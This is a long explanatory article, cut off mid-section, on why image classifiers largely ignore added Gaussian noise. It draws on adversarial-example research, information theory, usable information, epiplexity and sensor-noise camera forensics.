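# Why image classifiers ignore much of the random noise added to their input

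## The puzzle: a large change to the image, and the same label

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "space shuttle". Nearly all good ones today are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers that a training procedure sets from labelled examples. Most research on them uses ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted under 1,000 labels.

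If someone adds random grain to a photograph of a cat, much like the grain a camera produces in poor light, a trained classifier often still returns "cat". By the ordinary measure of distance between images, the grain moves the picture hundreds of times farther than certain changes that are invisible to a person but do alter the label. The puzzle is why such a large change so often leaves the label the same.

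### A picture as a list of numbers

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, has three brightness values per pixel, for red, green and blue. The input dimension, written d, is the total number of these values, 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528. Each value lies on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The photograph is therefore a point in a space with d axes, and any change to it is an arrow from that point to another.

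White noise, one of the simplest random changes to an image, adds an independent random number with mean zero to each of the 150,528 values. These numbers usually follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, and their standard deviation, σ, is the noise level. At σ = 0.1, about two thirds of the values change by less than a tenth of the range from black to white. The photograph looks grainy, but a person can still name the animal in it.

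The size of a change is the Euclidean length of its arrow (the L2 norm): square all the pixel differences, add them up, take the square root. For white noise each squared difference averages σ², so the sum averages dσ² and the length comes out close to

$$\sigma\sqrt{d} = 0.1 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 38.8.$$

Because there are so many independent draws, the large and small ones average out, and the length of a noise sample typically differs from 38.8 by only about 0.07. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) describe nearly all noisy copies of a photograph as lying close to the surface of a sphere of radius σ√d around the original. The greatest possible distance between two pictures, from solid black to solid white, is √d, or about 388, so the noise moves the photograph a tenth of that distance. Brightening every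 value in the photograph by 0.1 would be a change of the same size.

An image file cannot hold values below 0 or above 1, so experimenters usually clip whatever falls outside that range. At σ = 0.1, clipping shortens the arrow only a little unless the photograph has large areas of near-black or near-white, but it matters more with strong noise. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test set for damaged pictures. It applies 15 kinds of damage, including Gaussian noise, to ImageNet photographs at five severities each. The Gaussian noise levels are σ = 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38. At 0.38, the formula gives a length of about 147, while *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* (2023) reports a measured average of 99.3. Clipping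 probably explains most of the difference.

### From the numbers to a label

A classifier turns the d numbers into one score per label and returns the label with the highest score. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, write this as a function f from d numbers to L scores, with the label of a picture x given by

$$\hat{k}(x) = \operatorname{argmax}_k f_k(x).$$

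The network computes its scores from the input through a stack of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. Most of the experiments on this question use convolutional networks, in which a layer consists mainly of filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, say 3 by 3 for each colour. The layer places the grid over each spot in the image in turn, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds the products to get the filter's response at that spot. A filter with positive weights on its left side and negative weights on its right responds strongly wherever a bright area meets a dark one along a vertical edge. Between layers, the network applies a simple nonlinear step, typically setting negative responses to zero, and sometimes merges neighbouring responses into one. The numbers inside the network at any stage are called its activations.

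The network's weights start out random, and a training program adjusts them using batches of labelled photographs. A formula called the loss gives a higher number when the network assigns a lower probability to the correct label. The program calculates which way to adjust each weight slightly to lower the loss, makes those adjustments, and repeats the process many thousands of times. This method is called gradient descent. In ordinary training, the loss depends only on the probabilities the network assigns to the correct labels and has no term for noise.

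The scores vary continuously as the picture changes, but the label changes only at points where two scores tie for highest. The set of all such points is the decision boundary, which divides the space of pictures into regions, one or more per label. Noise changes the label only if its arrow carries the picture across the boundary. A very short arrow that points straight at the boundary may therefore change the label, even though an arrow of length 38.8 that runs alongside it does not.

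### Much shorter arrows that do change the label

Such short arrows exist and are not hard to find. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce another label they had chosen. They got AlexNet, a well-known network of the time, to label photographs of various things "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 per pixel value, which is a length of about 2.5 at d = 150,528. The altered photographs look the same as the originals. A change found by search, and as small as the search can make it, is called an adversarial perturbation.

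The same paper compares random noise with adversarial changes on small images of handwritten digits. For one network with two hidden layers, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 caused no errors on the training digits. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel value, a little more than half as large, caused an error on every one of them.

For ImageNet photographs the gap is far wider. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) tested ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network. For each test photograph they drew a random noise pattern and scaled it up until the network gave a wrong label. The median length at that point was 39.0, almost exactly the length in the running example. Their formula, taken literally, gives length zero to the roughly 24% of photographs that the network mislabels without noise. So among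 the photographs it labels correctly without noise, roughly two thirds keep the correct label under noise of length 39. When they instead searched for harmful changes of length at most 0.12, some 320 times shorter than the noise, accuracy fell from 75.2% to 41.1%, a larger drop than the noise caused.

Ford and colleagues added random noise with σ = 0.08, a length of about 31, to a photograph of a panda, and the classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". An adversarial search for the same wrong label found it at distance 0.189, and a search that accepted any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. Fawzi and colleagues relate this disparity to the image's dimension, d. If the boundary between labels is nearly flat, random noise has to be about √d times as long as the smallest change that alters the label. Adversarial perturbations are not limited to early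 networks. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) makes the claim in its title about the convolutional architecture in general.

### Pet photographs in increasing noise

Remez, Litany and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this tolerance in a small test in *Deep Class Aware Denoising*. They wanted to clean up noisy phone pictures with software specialised by subject, such as faces or pets, which requires a classifier to identify the subject while the picture is still noisy. They added increasing amounts of noise to photographs of pets and counted how often the label from Inception-v3, a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet, changed. More than 85% of the labels stayed the same, even with a large amount of noise. The noise levels ran from 5 to 55, apparently on the 0-to-255 scale of stored pixel values, which would be σ from about 0.02 to 0.22.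 The running example is a little below the middle of that range.

This is thin evidence, because the test used one network and "a few tens of images" from one category. If there were 30 photographs and 26 kept their label, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 70% to 95%. The two versions of the paper also count changes differently. The 2017 preprint counts any change in the most confident class. The shorter version, *Deep Class-Aware Image Denoising*, counts only changes to a label that is not a pet, so it would not count a Siamese cat relabeled as a Persian. ImageNet has many separate labels for breeds, so noise could change the breed label of many pets without adding to the second count.

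A follow-up, *Class-Aware Fully-Convolutional Gaussian and Poisson Denoising* (2018), put a classifier in front of five specialised denoisers and found that this worked as well as giving the system the true category. This is mild support, again for very coarse categories. The pet test shows that the effect exists and is easy to produce, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often it occurs.

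When Ford and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained Inception-v3, the same architecture that Remez and colleagues used, its accuracy fell from 75.9% on clean ImageNet photographs to an average of 40.3% over the five ImageNet-C noise levels. This is worse than the pet result would suggest, but it does not contradict that result, since the noise went higher and the network had to name the exact class. Accuracy under noise also depends on the network. In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) put 1,174 trained vision models through the same test with Gaussian noise. One model's accuracy fell from 85.84% to 76.62%, and another's from 75.46% to 40.34%. Performance depends on σ as well. For CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, *SwordBench* (2026) finds visible degradation from the third of the five severities, which is σ = 0.18. The invariance,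 or the tendency of the output to stay the same under a given kind of change, is therefore partial. It holds for many photographs at moderate noise and weakens as the noise grows.

### What "ignore" can mean

To say that a classifier ignores noise can mean at least three things, and it is worth giving them separate names.

Label invariance means that the returned label stays the same. Remez and colleagues counted cases of this. It is in one respect the weakest of the claims, because a label is a crude summary. A network might give "cat" a probability of 0.97 for the clean photograph and 0.41 for the noisy one, with every other label less probable in both cases. It would return "cat" both times, even though a good deal inside the network had evidently changed.

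Activation invariance means that the numbers inside the network, its activations, stay nearly the same when noise is added. They count as stable if the noise changes them much less than switching to a photograph of a different subject would. The comparison is needed because a layer that multiplied everything by one thousandth would make all changes tiny, even those between a cat and a lorry. Activation invariance usually brings label invariance with it. But if the clean photograph is already very close to the decision boundary, with "cat" and "fox" almost tied, a slight shift in the activations can change the label.

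Erasure means that nobody could work out from the activations what noise was added, or whether any was added at all. This is a much stronger claim than activation invariance. If a layer passes on the broad shapes in a picture at full strength and the fine grain at one thousandth of its strength, its activations barely respond to noise by the measure above. But a later layer could recover the grain by multiplying it by a thousand, provided the computer's rounding had not removed it.

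To test label invariance, one counts how often the label stays the same after noise is added. To test activation invariance, one runs the clean and noisy photographs through the network and measures the distance between the two sets of activations. Erasure is harder to check, because the obvious method is to train a second program to detect the noise from the activations, and if that program fails, a better one might still succeed.

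There is some evidence that a classifier can cope with noise fairly well without erasing it. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) describes a network trained on ImageNet photographs, a tenth of which had strong Gaussian noise, and tested on a set where half did. Accuracy was 48.9% on the whole test set and 43.0% on the noisy half, a modest loss. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on a latent space, a neural network's internal description of each picture, and the output of these classifiers helped to separate the noisy photographs from the clean ones. That internal description, at least, still held a trace of the noise. The trace may be very small, since it takes only one bit to record whether a picture contains noise, while a record of the noise itself would have to cover 150,528 separate random draws.

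## How much information noise adds, and how little of it concerns the label

A full record of the noise in the running example (σ = 0.1 on a 224 by 224 photograph) takes about a million bits, while the photograph's label takes at most ten. Both numbers come from information theory, which Claude Shannon developed in the 1940s to calculate how many bits a message needs.

### A million bits of noise

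Entropy is the average number of bits that an ideal code needs to record the outcome of a random variable. If the variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0 because its outcome is certain. A label picked with equal probability from a list of 1,000 has an entropy of log₂ 1000 ≈ 9.97 bits. The entropy is lower if some labels are more common than others, so an ImageNet label has at most about 10 bits.

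Picture files usually store each brightness value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and on that scale σ = 0.1 is a standard deviation of 25.5 grey levels. Suppose the computer rounds the noise to whole grey levels too. The probability of drawing a particular level k is then very nearly the height of the bell curve at k. With s for the standard deviation in grey levels, minus the logarithm of that height is

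$$\log_2\left(s\sqrt{2\pi}\right) + \frac{k^2}{2s^2}\log_2 e.$$

Since k² averages s², the second term averages ½ log₂ e, and the entropy of the noise in one pixel value comes to

$$H \approx \log_2\left(s\sqrt{2\pi e}\right) = \log_2(25.5 \times 4.13) \approx 6.7 \text{ bits}.$$

The entropies of independent draws add up, so the noise in the whole picture has 150,528 times the entropy of one draw, or about 1.01 million bits (126 kilobytes). The uncompressed picture file holds 8 bits per value, or 1.2 million bits in all, so the noise alone would fill 84% of it.

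The figure of a million bits applies to pictures whose pixel values are rounded to 256 brightness levels. Each halving of the step between levels adds one bit per pixel value, and without rounding the entropy has no upper limit. The calculation also leaves out clipping, which lowers the entropy. The reduction is largest for a solid black or solid white picture, where clipping returns half of the noisy values to their original value. Even then, about 3.9 bits per value remain, or about 580,000 bits for the picture.

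File sizes give a rough check on how much information noise adds. A lossless format such as PNG shortens a file by exploiting regularities in the picture, and white noise has none. In *Laconic Image Classification*, Carrasco, Hogan and Pérez (2020) use PNG file size as their working measure of an image's entropy and note that additive noise may make the file larger.

### None of it concerns the label

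The mutual information between two variables is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For a picture X and its label Y,

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X),$$

where H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about the label that remains for someone who has seen the picture. The quantity is symmetric, it is zero when the variables are independent, and it can't exceed the entropy of either one. A picture's mutual information with an ImageNet label is therefore at most 9.97 bits, however many megabytes the picture occupies.

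Now let X be the clean photograph, N the noise, and Z = X + N the noisy photograph. The noise is independent of both the photograph and its label. Two lines then settle what it does to the information in the input:

$$H(Z) \ge H(Z\mid X) = H(N)$$

$$I(Z;Y) \le I(X,Z;Y) = I(X;Y) + I(Z;Y\mid X) = I(X;Y)$$

The first line holds because learning X can't, on average, make Z more uncertain, and once X is known, the only uncertainty left in Z comes from the noise. So the noisy input has an entropy of at least a million bits. The second line holds because the clean and noisy pictures together contain at least as much information about the label as the noisy one alone. Once the clean picture is known, the noisy copy adds nothing about the label, so I(Z;Y|X) is zero. The noisy picture therefore contains no more information about the animal than the clean one.

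The second line is a case of the data processing inequality, the rule that no operation on data can increase the information the data hold about something else unless the operation has separate access to that thing. The inequality also limits the classifier. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in machine learning, states that no representation T computed from an input can convey more about the label than the input did. Each layer of a trained network can therefore preserve or lose label information but can't create it.

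These are upper bounds. Noise may well make I(Z;Y) smaller than I(X;Y), for instance by hiding the faint markings that separate two breeds of cat. Mutual information also measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could learn, which may be far more than a real classifier extracts.

### What an ideal summary would keep

A classifier has to get from a million bits or more down to ten. Statisticians have a name for a summary that loses nothing of value on the way. A representation T of the noisy input Z is sufficient for the label if

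$$I(T;Y) = I(Z;Y),$$

so that someone who has T would learn nothing more about the label by looking at Z. The input itself is trivially sufficient, noise and all. A minimal sufficient representation is the leanest of the sufficient ones. It has the lowest mutual information with the input, and one can compute it from any other sufficient representation.

For a classification task, the probabilities of the 1,000 labels given the picture contain all of the picture's information about the label. When the picture leaves no doubt about the label, these probabilities amount to the label's name.

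*Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) states that exact minimal sufficient statistics exist only for special distributions. For labels that seems too strong, because the list of label probabilities for an image is always such a statistic. In practice, though, two photographs hardly ever have exactly the same 1,000 probabilities, so an exactly sufficient representation must distinguish nearly all photographs, even those whose probabilities differ only in the ninth decimal place. Giving up a little label information for a much shorter description would be more useful.

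Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, turned that bargain into a formula. In the notation used here, they look for the representation T, possibly with some randomness of its own, that minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = I(T;Z) - \beta\, I(T;Y).$$

I(T;Z) is the number of bits T retains about the input, which should be small, and I(T;Y) is the number it retains about the label, which should be large, hence the minus sign. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) calls these quantities complexity and relevance. The parameter β sets the trade-off between them, so that gaining one bit about the label justifies retaining up to β more bits about the input. At β = 0 the label has no effect, and the best T maps every picture to the same point. As β grows without limit, keeping T short matters less and less, and T retains increasingly fine detail that bears on the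 label.

Such a summary should leave out noise at every value of β. If T already records the exact colour of a patch of plain background, also recording the noise there would increase the complexity by as much as 6.7 bits per pixel value without increasing the relevance.

T can't hold more bits about the label than about the input, so when β is 1 or less, nothing is worth keeping. If every input determines its label, the best T for any finite β above 1 keeps the label and drops everything else.

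Ordinary training doesn't minimise this formula, and researchers dispute whether trained networks come near the ideal it describes, partly because information inside a network is hard to measure.

### The same noise as evidence

The formula can't be applied until someone has chosen Y. Tishby and colleagues illustrate this with recorded speech. If the task is to transcribe the words, Y is the transcript, whose entropy is orders of magnitude lower than that of the sound wave. If the task is to recognise the speaker, Y is a name, and features of the voice that don't affect the transcript become relevant.

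Some of the grain in a digital photograph changes with every exposure, but part of it is permanent, because the light-sensitive elements of a sensor do not all respond equally to the same light. Small manufacturing imperfections cause these differences, which leave the same faint pattern on every picture the sensor takes. Forensic scientists call this pattern photo-response non-uniformity, or PRNU, and Kirchner (2022) describes it as "weak yet deterministic". PRNU isn't white noise in the strict sense, since it repeats from picture to picture and grows with the brightness of the scene, but in any one photograph it looks like the rest of the grain.

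The standard way of identifying a camera from this pattern dates from the mid-2000s. Croitoru, Hondru and Ionescu (2025), in *PRNU-Bench*, set it out in three steps. The examiner begins with n pictures from a known camera, runs a denoising program D on each picture Iᵢ, and subtracts the result from the original. What remains is the residual, which is mostly noise. Averaging the residuals gives the camera's fingerprint K:

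$$R_i = I_i - D(I_i), \qquad K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i$$

The averaging shrinks whatever differs from one exposure to the next and leaves the permanent pattern standing. The examiner then extracts the residual R from a picture of unknown origin and computes its correlation with the fingerprint,

$$\rho = \frac{\langle K-\bar K,\; R-\bar R\rangle}{\lVert K-\bar K\rVert\,\lVert R-\bar R\rVert}.$$

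The bars stand for averages over the pixels, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the two patterns pixel by pixel and adding up the products. Unrelated patterns give a value near 0, and matching patterns give a higher one. The picture of the cat interferes with this comparison, so the denoiser isolates it for the examiner to subtract.

Croitoru and colleagues photographed an office with 126 sensors and set 76 aside for evaluation. They tested the correlation method with only five reference pictures per camera, though it typically needs more than 50. With a classic denoising filter, the method picked the right camera out of the 76 for 29.13% of the test pictures, compared with 1.3% for guessing. A modern neural denoiser raised the figure to 58.97%, and the team's own system reached 73.65%.

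Part of that system is a ResNet-50, the same architecture that ignores so much noise when it classifies ImageNet photographs, and its training started from ImageNet weights. The researchers made its task easier by giving it the fingerprint multiplied pixel by pixel with the residual, so it doesn't have to separate the noise from the scene.

With more reference material, the method is strong enough for forensic work. In *Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification*, Goljan, Fridrich and Filler (2009) ran it on over a million Flickr pictures taken with 6,896 cameras. *Forensic Camera Identification* (2024) credits that test with making the method standard for use in court, though it also reports concerns about the effect of a camera's ISO setting, which controls its sensitivity to light. Identifying one of 6,896 cameras can take up to 12.8 bits, which is more than an ImageNet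 label takes.

Shrinking a picture makes it much harder to tell which camera took it, but has little effect on how easily we can recognise a cat in it. Using correlation with the neural denoiser, Croitoru and colleagues identified the right camera for 58.97% of pictures at 1,400 by 1,400 pixels, 40.97% at 1,024 by 1,024 and only 13.31% at 768 by 768. A typical classifier works at 224 by 224, where the camera's fingerprint has presumably almost vanished but the cat is still easy to recognise.

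Sensor noise is irrelevant to naming an animal only as long as it is independent of the animal. If one photographer had taken every lynx picture in a training set, the noise pattern of that photographer's sensor would be evidence for "lynx", and a network might learn to use it. Croitoru and colleagues had to prevent the reverse problem, in which the scene reveals the camera. If one device's pictures all came from a holiday in Rome and another's from an office in New York, a program could tell the devices apart without using the noise. They therefore took every picture in the same office, with the reference pictures facing one side of the room and the test pictures facing the other.

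### Why losing some label information often costs little

Strong noise destroys some of the information about the label, but the label is often still recognizable because a photograph contains several pieces of evidence for it. A cat's ears, muzzle, fur and outline all suggest that the animal is a cat, so a viewer who can't make out one of them can still use the others.

Suppose a label depends on whether two bits in the input are equal. Either bit alone gives no information about the label, so losing one is as bad as losing both. Information theorists call this synergy. The opposite case, in which each part alone is enough to determine the label, is called redundancy.

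Carrasco and colleagues measured how much information a photograph can lose before a classifier mislabels it. They took 300 ImageNet pictures, 15 from each of 20 broad classes such as "bear" and "vehicle", and four networks trained on ImageNet. For each picture, a search program reduced the number of colours, lowered the resolution, cropped the edges or combined all three to find the smallest PNG file that the network still labelled correctly. Every intermediate picture had to get the correct label too, so that a lucky guess on an almost blank image wouldn't count. The best of the four networks still gave the correct label with 2–6% of the original information on average. The search was approximate, so the true minimum may be lower.

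Even 2% of the file is far more information than the label requires. If the original file were 100 kilobytes, 2% of it would be 16,000 bits, whereas identifying one of 20 classes takes at most 4.3 bits. A search that used the network at every step selected which 2% to keep, whereas random noise removes information without regard to what the network uses. The remaining information also suited that particular network. Given the best network's smallest pictures under all three reductions, a plain ResNet-50 classified only 11.7% correctly, while people classified 74% correctly.

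The networks were already old in 2020, and nobody had trained them for such pictures. People needed 54–59% as much information as the best network when pictures were reduced in colour or resolution, but 143% as much when they were cropped. The interface was harder to use for cropping, which may explain part of that last figure.

A second study is more relevant to the effect of noise because it separates coarse detail from fine. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that span the frame to ripples a few pixels wide. A pattern's spatial frequency is the number of waves that fit across the picture. In *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024) filtered ImageNet photographs to keep one band of frequencies at a time, and trained a new ResNet-50 on each band.

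Every band gave an accuracy above 60%. The band from 30 to 45 waves gave more than 65%, although a person can't recognise the pictures in it. For comparison, the ResNet-50 that Rusak and colleagues tested, which was trained differently, got 75.2% on whole photographs.

Another experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and split each photograph into bands according to how much the set varies along each direction in pixel space. Five of the 3,072 directions account for 90% of the variation. A network trained only on the last band, where the photographs vary least, still reached 20% accuracy, twice the rate of guessing.

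These accuracies show that the bands repeat some of the same information about the label. By Fano's inequality, a guess that is right 60% of the time, on 1,000 equally common labels, leaves at most 0.97 bits of doubt about whether it is right, plus 0.4 × log₂ 999 ≈ 3.99 bits about which other label applies when it is wrong. The label carries log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits, so each band holds at least 9.97 − 4.96 ≈ 5 bits about it. If three bands repeated nothing, they would together hold at least 15 bits, which is more than the label carries. The filters have soft edges, so neighbouring bands overlap slightly, but that is unlikely to account for so much repetition.

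Ramesh and colleagues also estimate the redundancy directly, and find that bands other than the most variable one contribute very little unique information about the label. This estimate deserves less weight because it treats pictures and labels as jointly Gaussian, which they concede could be a poor approximation. It also defines the redundancy of two bands as the smaller of their two amounts of label information, so the band with less can never contribute anything unique.

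White noise is equally strong at all spatial frequencies, while the strength of the wave patterns in photographs falls roughly in proportion to 1/f as the frequency f rises. As noise increases, it therefore obscures fine detail before broad shapes. In M3ED, a collection of recordings that includes driving scenes, Ramesh and colleagues found that the camera's own noise stayed below the signal even in the weakest directions. But that noise had a variance of only 1.41, presumably in squared grey levels, compared with 650 in the running example, where σ = 0.1. At that level, much of the fine detail that their high-frequency networks relied on is probably lost.

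An ordinary classifier may make little use of the fine detail that white noise damages most. Ramesh and colleagues took a network trained on whole ImageNet photographs and removed all frequencies below 30 from the test pictures. Its accuracy fell to 0.1%, the same as guessing. The network had been relying on broad shapes, which white noise damages least. The filtered pictures still contained all the frequencies from 30 to 45, and a network of the same design trained on that band alone could choose the right label about two times in three.

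## Information that a limited observer can use

The network trained on fine detail could use that detail to choose a label, but the network trained on whole photographs could not. Mutual information can't measure this difference because it depends only on the pictures and their labels, not on which network is classifying them.

Denoising raises the same problem. Suppose a program cleans up a noisy photograph before it goes to a classifier. The cleaned picture contains no more information about the label than the noisy one, by the data processing inequality. It probably contains a little less, since a denoiser removes some real detail along with the noise. Yet the classifier may label the cleaned picture more accurately. A layer that removes noise inside a network may help later layers in the same way.

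Shannon's measure rules this out only because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) compare entropy to a betting game in which correct guesses earn a reward. Under the standard definition, the gambler can use any prediction scheme, however complex. Xu, Zhao and colleagues restrict the gambler to a fixed set of schemes and measure how much the picture helps under that restriction.

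### A measure that depends on the observer

The set of permitted schemes is the predictive family, written V. Each member f is a model that takes a picture x, or no picture at all (written ∅), and returns a probability for every label. The predictive V-information from picture to label is

$$I_V(X \to Y) = \inf_{f\in V}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\right] - \inf_{f\in V}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\right].$$

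The first term is the lowest average loss, in bits, that any model in the family V can achieve when predicting the label without the picture, and the second is the lowest average loss with the picture. Their difference is the usable information. Classifiers are usually trained to minimize the loss in the second term, so training a network amounts to searching V for the model that extracts the most information about the label from the pictures.

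Xu and colleagues require that the observer always be allowed to ignore the picture, which keeps V-information from falling below zero. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. If X is independent of Y, V-information is zero for every family V, so no observer can learn anything about the label from white noise alone.

A three-pixel picture shows how processing can raise usable information. The label is "black" or "white" with equal probability, and all three pixels start in the label's colour. Noise then flips each pixel independently with probability 0.2. The observer may look only at the top pixel before giving a probability for each label. That pixel has the wrong colour 20% of the time, which leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty about the label, so the observer can use 0.278 of the label's 1 bit.

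Now a denoising step sets all three pixels to whichever colour is in the majority. The majority is wrong only if at least two pixels flipped, which happens with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104. The observer still looks only at the top pixel, but the probability that this pixel is wrong has fallen from 0.2 to 0.104.

| | Noisy picture | After the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with the label | 0.594 bits | 0.518 bits |
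| Usable by an observer of the top pixel | 0.278 bits | 0.518 bits |

The vote destroys some information about the label. Three matching pixels are stronger evidence than two against one, and the cleaned picture no longer shows which occurred. An observer who could read all three noisy pixels would lose 0.076 bits by denoising. The observer who sees only the top pixel gains 0.240 bits because the vote combines all three pixels, which that observer can't do.

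The later layers of a network are a limited observer in this sense. They can do less computation than the whole network, so an early layer can make information usable to them by doing part of the computation first. If the observer is the whole network, this doesn't increase the usable information, because that observer's computation already includes the early layers.

Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. Shannon's inequality still holds in the example, as the first row of the table shows, but V-information does not satisfy a similar inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) more carefully states that a computed feature creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

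Pointwise V-information applies to single examples, comparing the number of bits needed to encode a label with and without its picture. It can detect damage even when the predicted label doesn't change. Suppose 1,000 labels are equally common, and the best model in V gives "cat" a probability of 0.97 for a clean photograph and 0.41 for a noisy copy. The label stays the same, but the usable information falls from 9.92 to 8.68 bits. The pointwise value can also be negative, which, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains, means that the model would have done better to ignore the input. If the noise pushed the probability of "cat" down to 0.0001, the value would be −3.32 bits.

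### A label encrypted in the noise

In an extreme case, a picture can contain all the information about its label in a form that no one can use. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with encrypted text, and noise can illustrate it too.

Suppose we take the number of one of the 1,000 labels, append a long string of random digits, and encrypt the result with RSA, a common cipher whose encryption key can be public. We then write the resulting string of about 2,000 bits into a solid grey picture. Each bit changes one pixel value, raising it by 0.1 if the bit is 1 and lowering it by 0.1 if the bit is 0. We change the other 148,000 or so values in the same way, using coin flips as the bits. The changes look like white noise with σ = 0.1, except that each has only two possible values.

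For a given key, each encrypted string corresponds to exactly one message. The picture therefore determines the label, and their mutual information is the full 9.97 bits. An observer with unlimited time could break the cipher and read it. For any program that has to finish in a reasonable time, the usable information is practically zero, provided that RSA is as secure as cryptographers believe. Someone who holds the private key can decrypt the string and write the label's name on the picture, which raises the usable information from almost nothing to 9.97 bits. (The random digits are necessary. Without them, anyone could encrypt all 1,000 labels with the public key and look for the match.)

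A classifier that ignored this noise would discard 9.97 bits of Shannon information, none of which it could have used. Its observable behaviour would be the same as with ordinary noise unrelated to the label. So when a classifier ignores a pattern, that is not enough to show that the pattern is independent of the label.

Information can be hard to extract even when it isn't encrypted. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a network's internal description may encode the label in such a nonlinear form that it has high mutual information with the label but little usable information about it. A later stage that can only compute weighted sums would get little information about the label from this description.

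### Program length plus coding cost

V-information requires choosing a label first. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) instead asks how much a limited observer could learn from a data set as a whole, and how much of it would still look random.

Their definition starts from the problem of sending data in as few bits as possible. The sender first transmits a program P that assigns a probability to every possible data set, and then transmits the actual data x in a code based on those probabilities, which takes log₂ 1/P(x) bits. A longer program can describe more regularities and so shorten the second part. Finzi and colleagues allow only programs that run within a time limit T, and choose the one with the smallest expected total:

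$$P^* = \operatorname*{arg\,min}_{P \text{ within } T}\left\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

$$S_T(X) = |P^*|, \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P^*(X)}\right]$$

Here |P| is the program's length in bits. S_T, the epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), is the amount of structure worth writing into the program. H_T, the time-bounded entropy, is the information that remains unpredictable even with the best program.

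A very short program can give every sequence of n fair coin flips the same probability, 2⁻ⁿ. If that program is c bits long, it and the encoded flips take n + c bits in total, so the best program's total can't be higher. The best program still needs at least n bits on average to encode the flips, because no code can beat the Shannon entropy, so its own length is at most c bits. Uniform noise therefore has a time-bounded entropy of about n bits, practically the maximum, and almost no epiplexity.

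The argument also works for Gaussian noise if the program uses the formula for the bell curve instead of equal probabilities. In the running example, each noise pattern takes 1.01 million bits to encode, while the program describing the distribution might take a few thousand. Encoding a thousand patterns would take about a billion bits, but the program would be no longer. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 is low on both measures because a short program predicts it completely. Data with high epiplexity have regularities that take a long program to describe.

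### Noise from a computer

In most experiments, the noise comes from a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long list of numbers, so it isn't strictly random. If the seed has 64 bits, a noise pattern that seems to contain a million bits has a Shannon entropy of at most 64 bits, because the seed determines the whole pattern.

A theorem by Finzi and colleagues explains why it is still reasonable to count a million. Let G be a secure generator that stretches k random bits, written U_k, into n. "Secure" means that no program running in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length) can tell the output from true coin flips with an advantage greater than ε(k), a number that shrinks very fast as the seed gets longer. For observers limited to polynomial time,

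$$n - 2 - n\varepsilon(k) < H_{\text{Poly}}(G(U_k)) \le n + c,$$

$$S_{\text{Poly}}(G(U_k)) \le c + n\varepsilon(k).$$

To such an observer, pseudorandom numbers look almost as unpredictable as real coin flips and have almost nothing to learn in them.

The proof uses any good compressor as a test for fake randomness. If a fast program P encodes a sequence in at least t fewer bits than n, it must give that sequence a probability of at least 2^−(n−t). Probabilities add up to 1, so there are at most 2^(n−t) such sequences, and a truly random sequence is one of them with probability at most 2^−t. For the generator's output, the probability is at most 2^−t + ε(k), since otherwise P could be used to tell it apart from coin flips. Adding this up over t from 1 to n shows that P saves at most 1 + nε(k) bits on average. The program and the encoded output together take at most n + c bits, so hardly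 any are left for the program.

The theorem holds only if secure generators exist, which cryptographers assume but have not proved. It also describes what happens as seeds grow longer, not what happens at a particular seed length. Many generators in everyday use do not meet the cryptographic standard. Still, to exploit a generator's internal workings, a classifier would have to discover them from pictures, which seems very unlikely.

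If the observer were given the seed and the generator's code, the noise would be entirely predictable, and the classifier could subtract it exactly. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) makes the similar point that the epiplexity of simulated market data can collapse once the observer has the simulator's code.

### Counting only the label

An image classifier doesn't need to predict pixels. Finzi and colleagues therefore define a conditional version, with image classification as their example. The program receives the picture for free and has to encode only the label:

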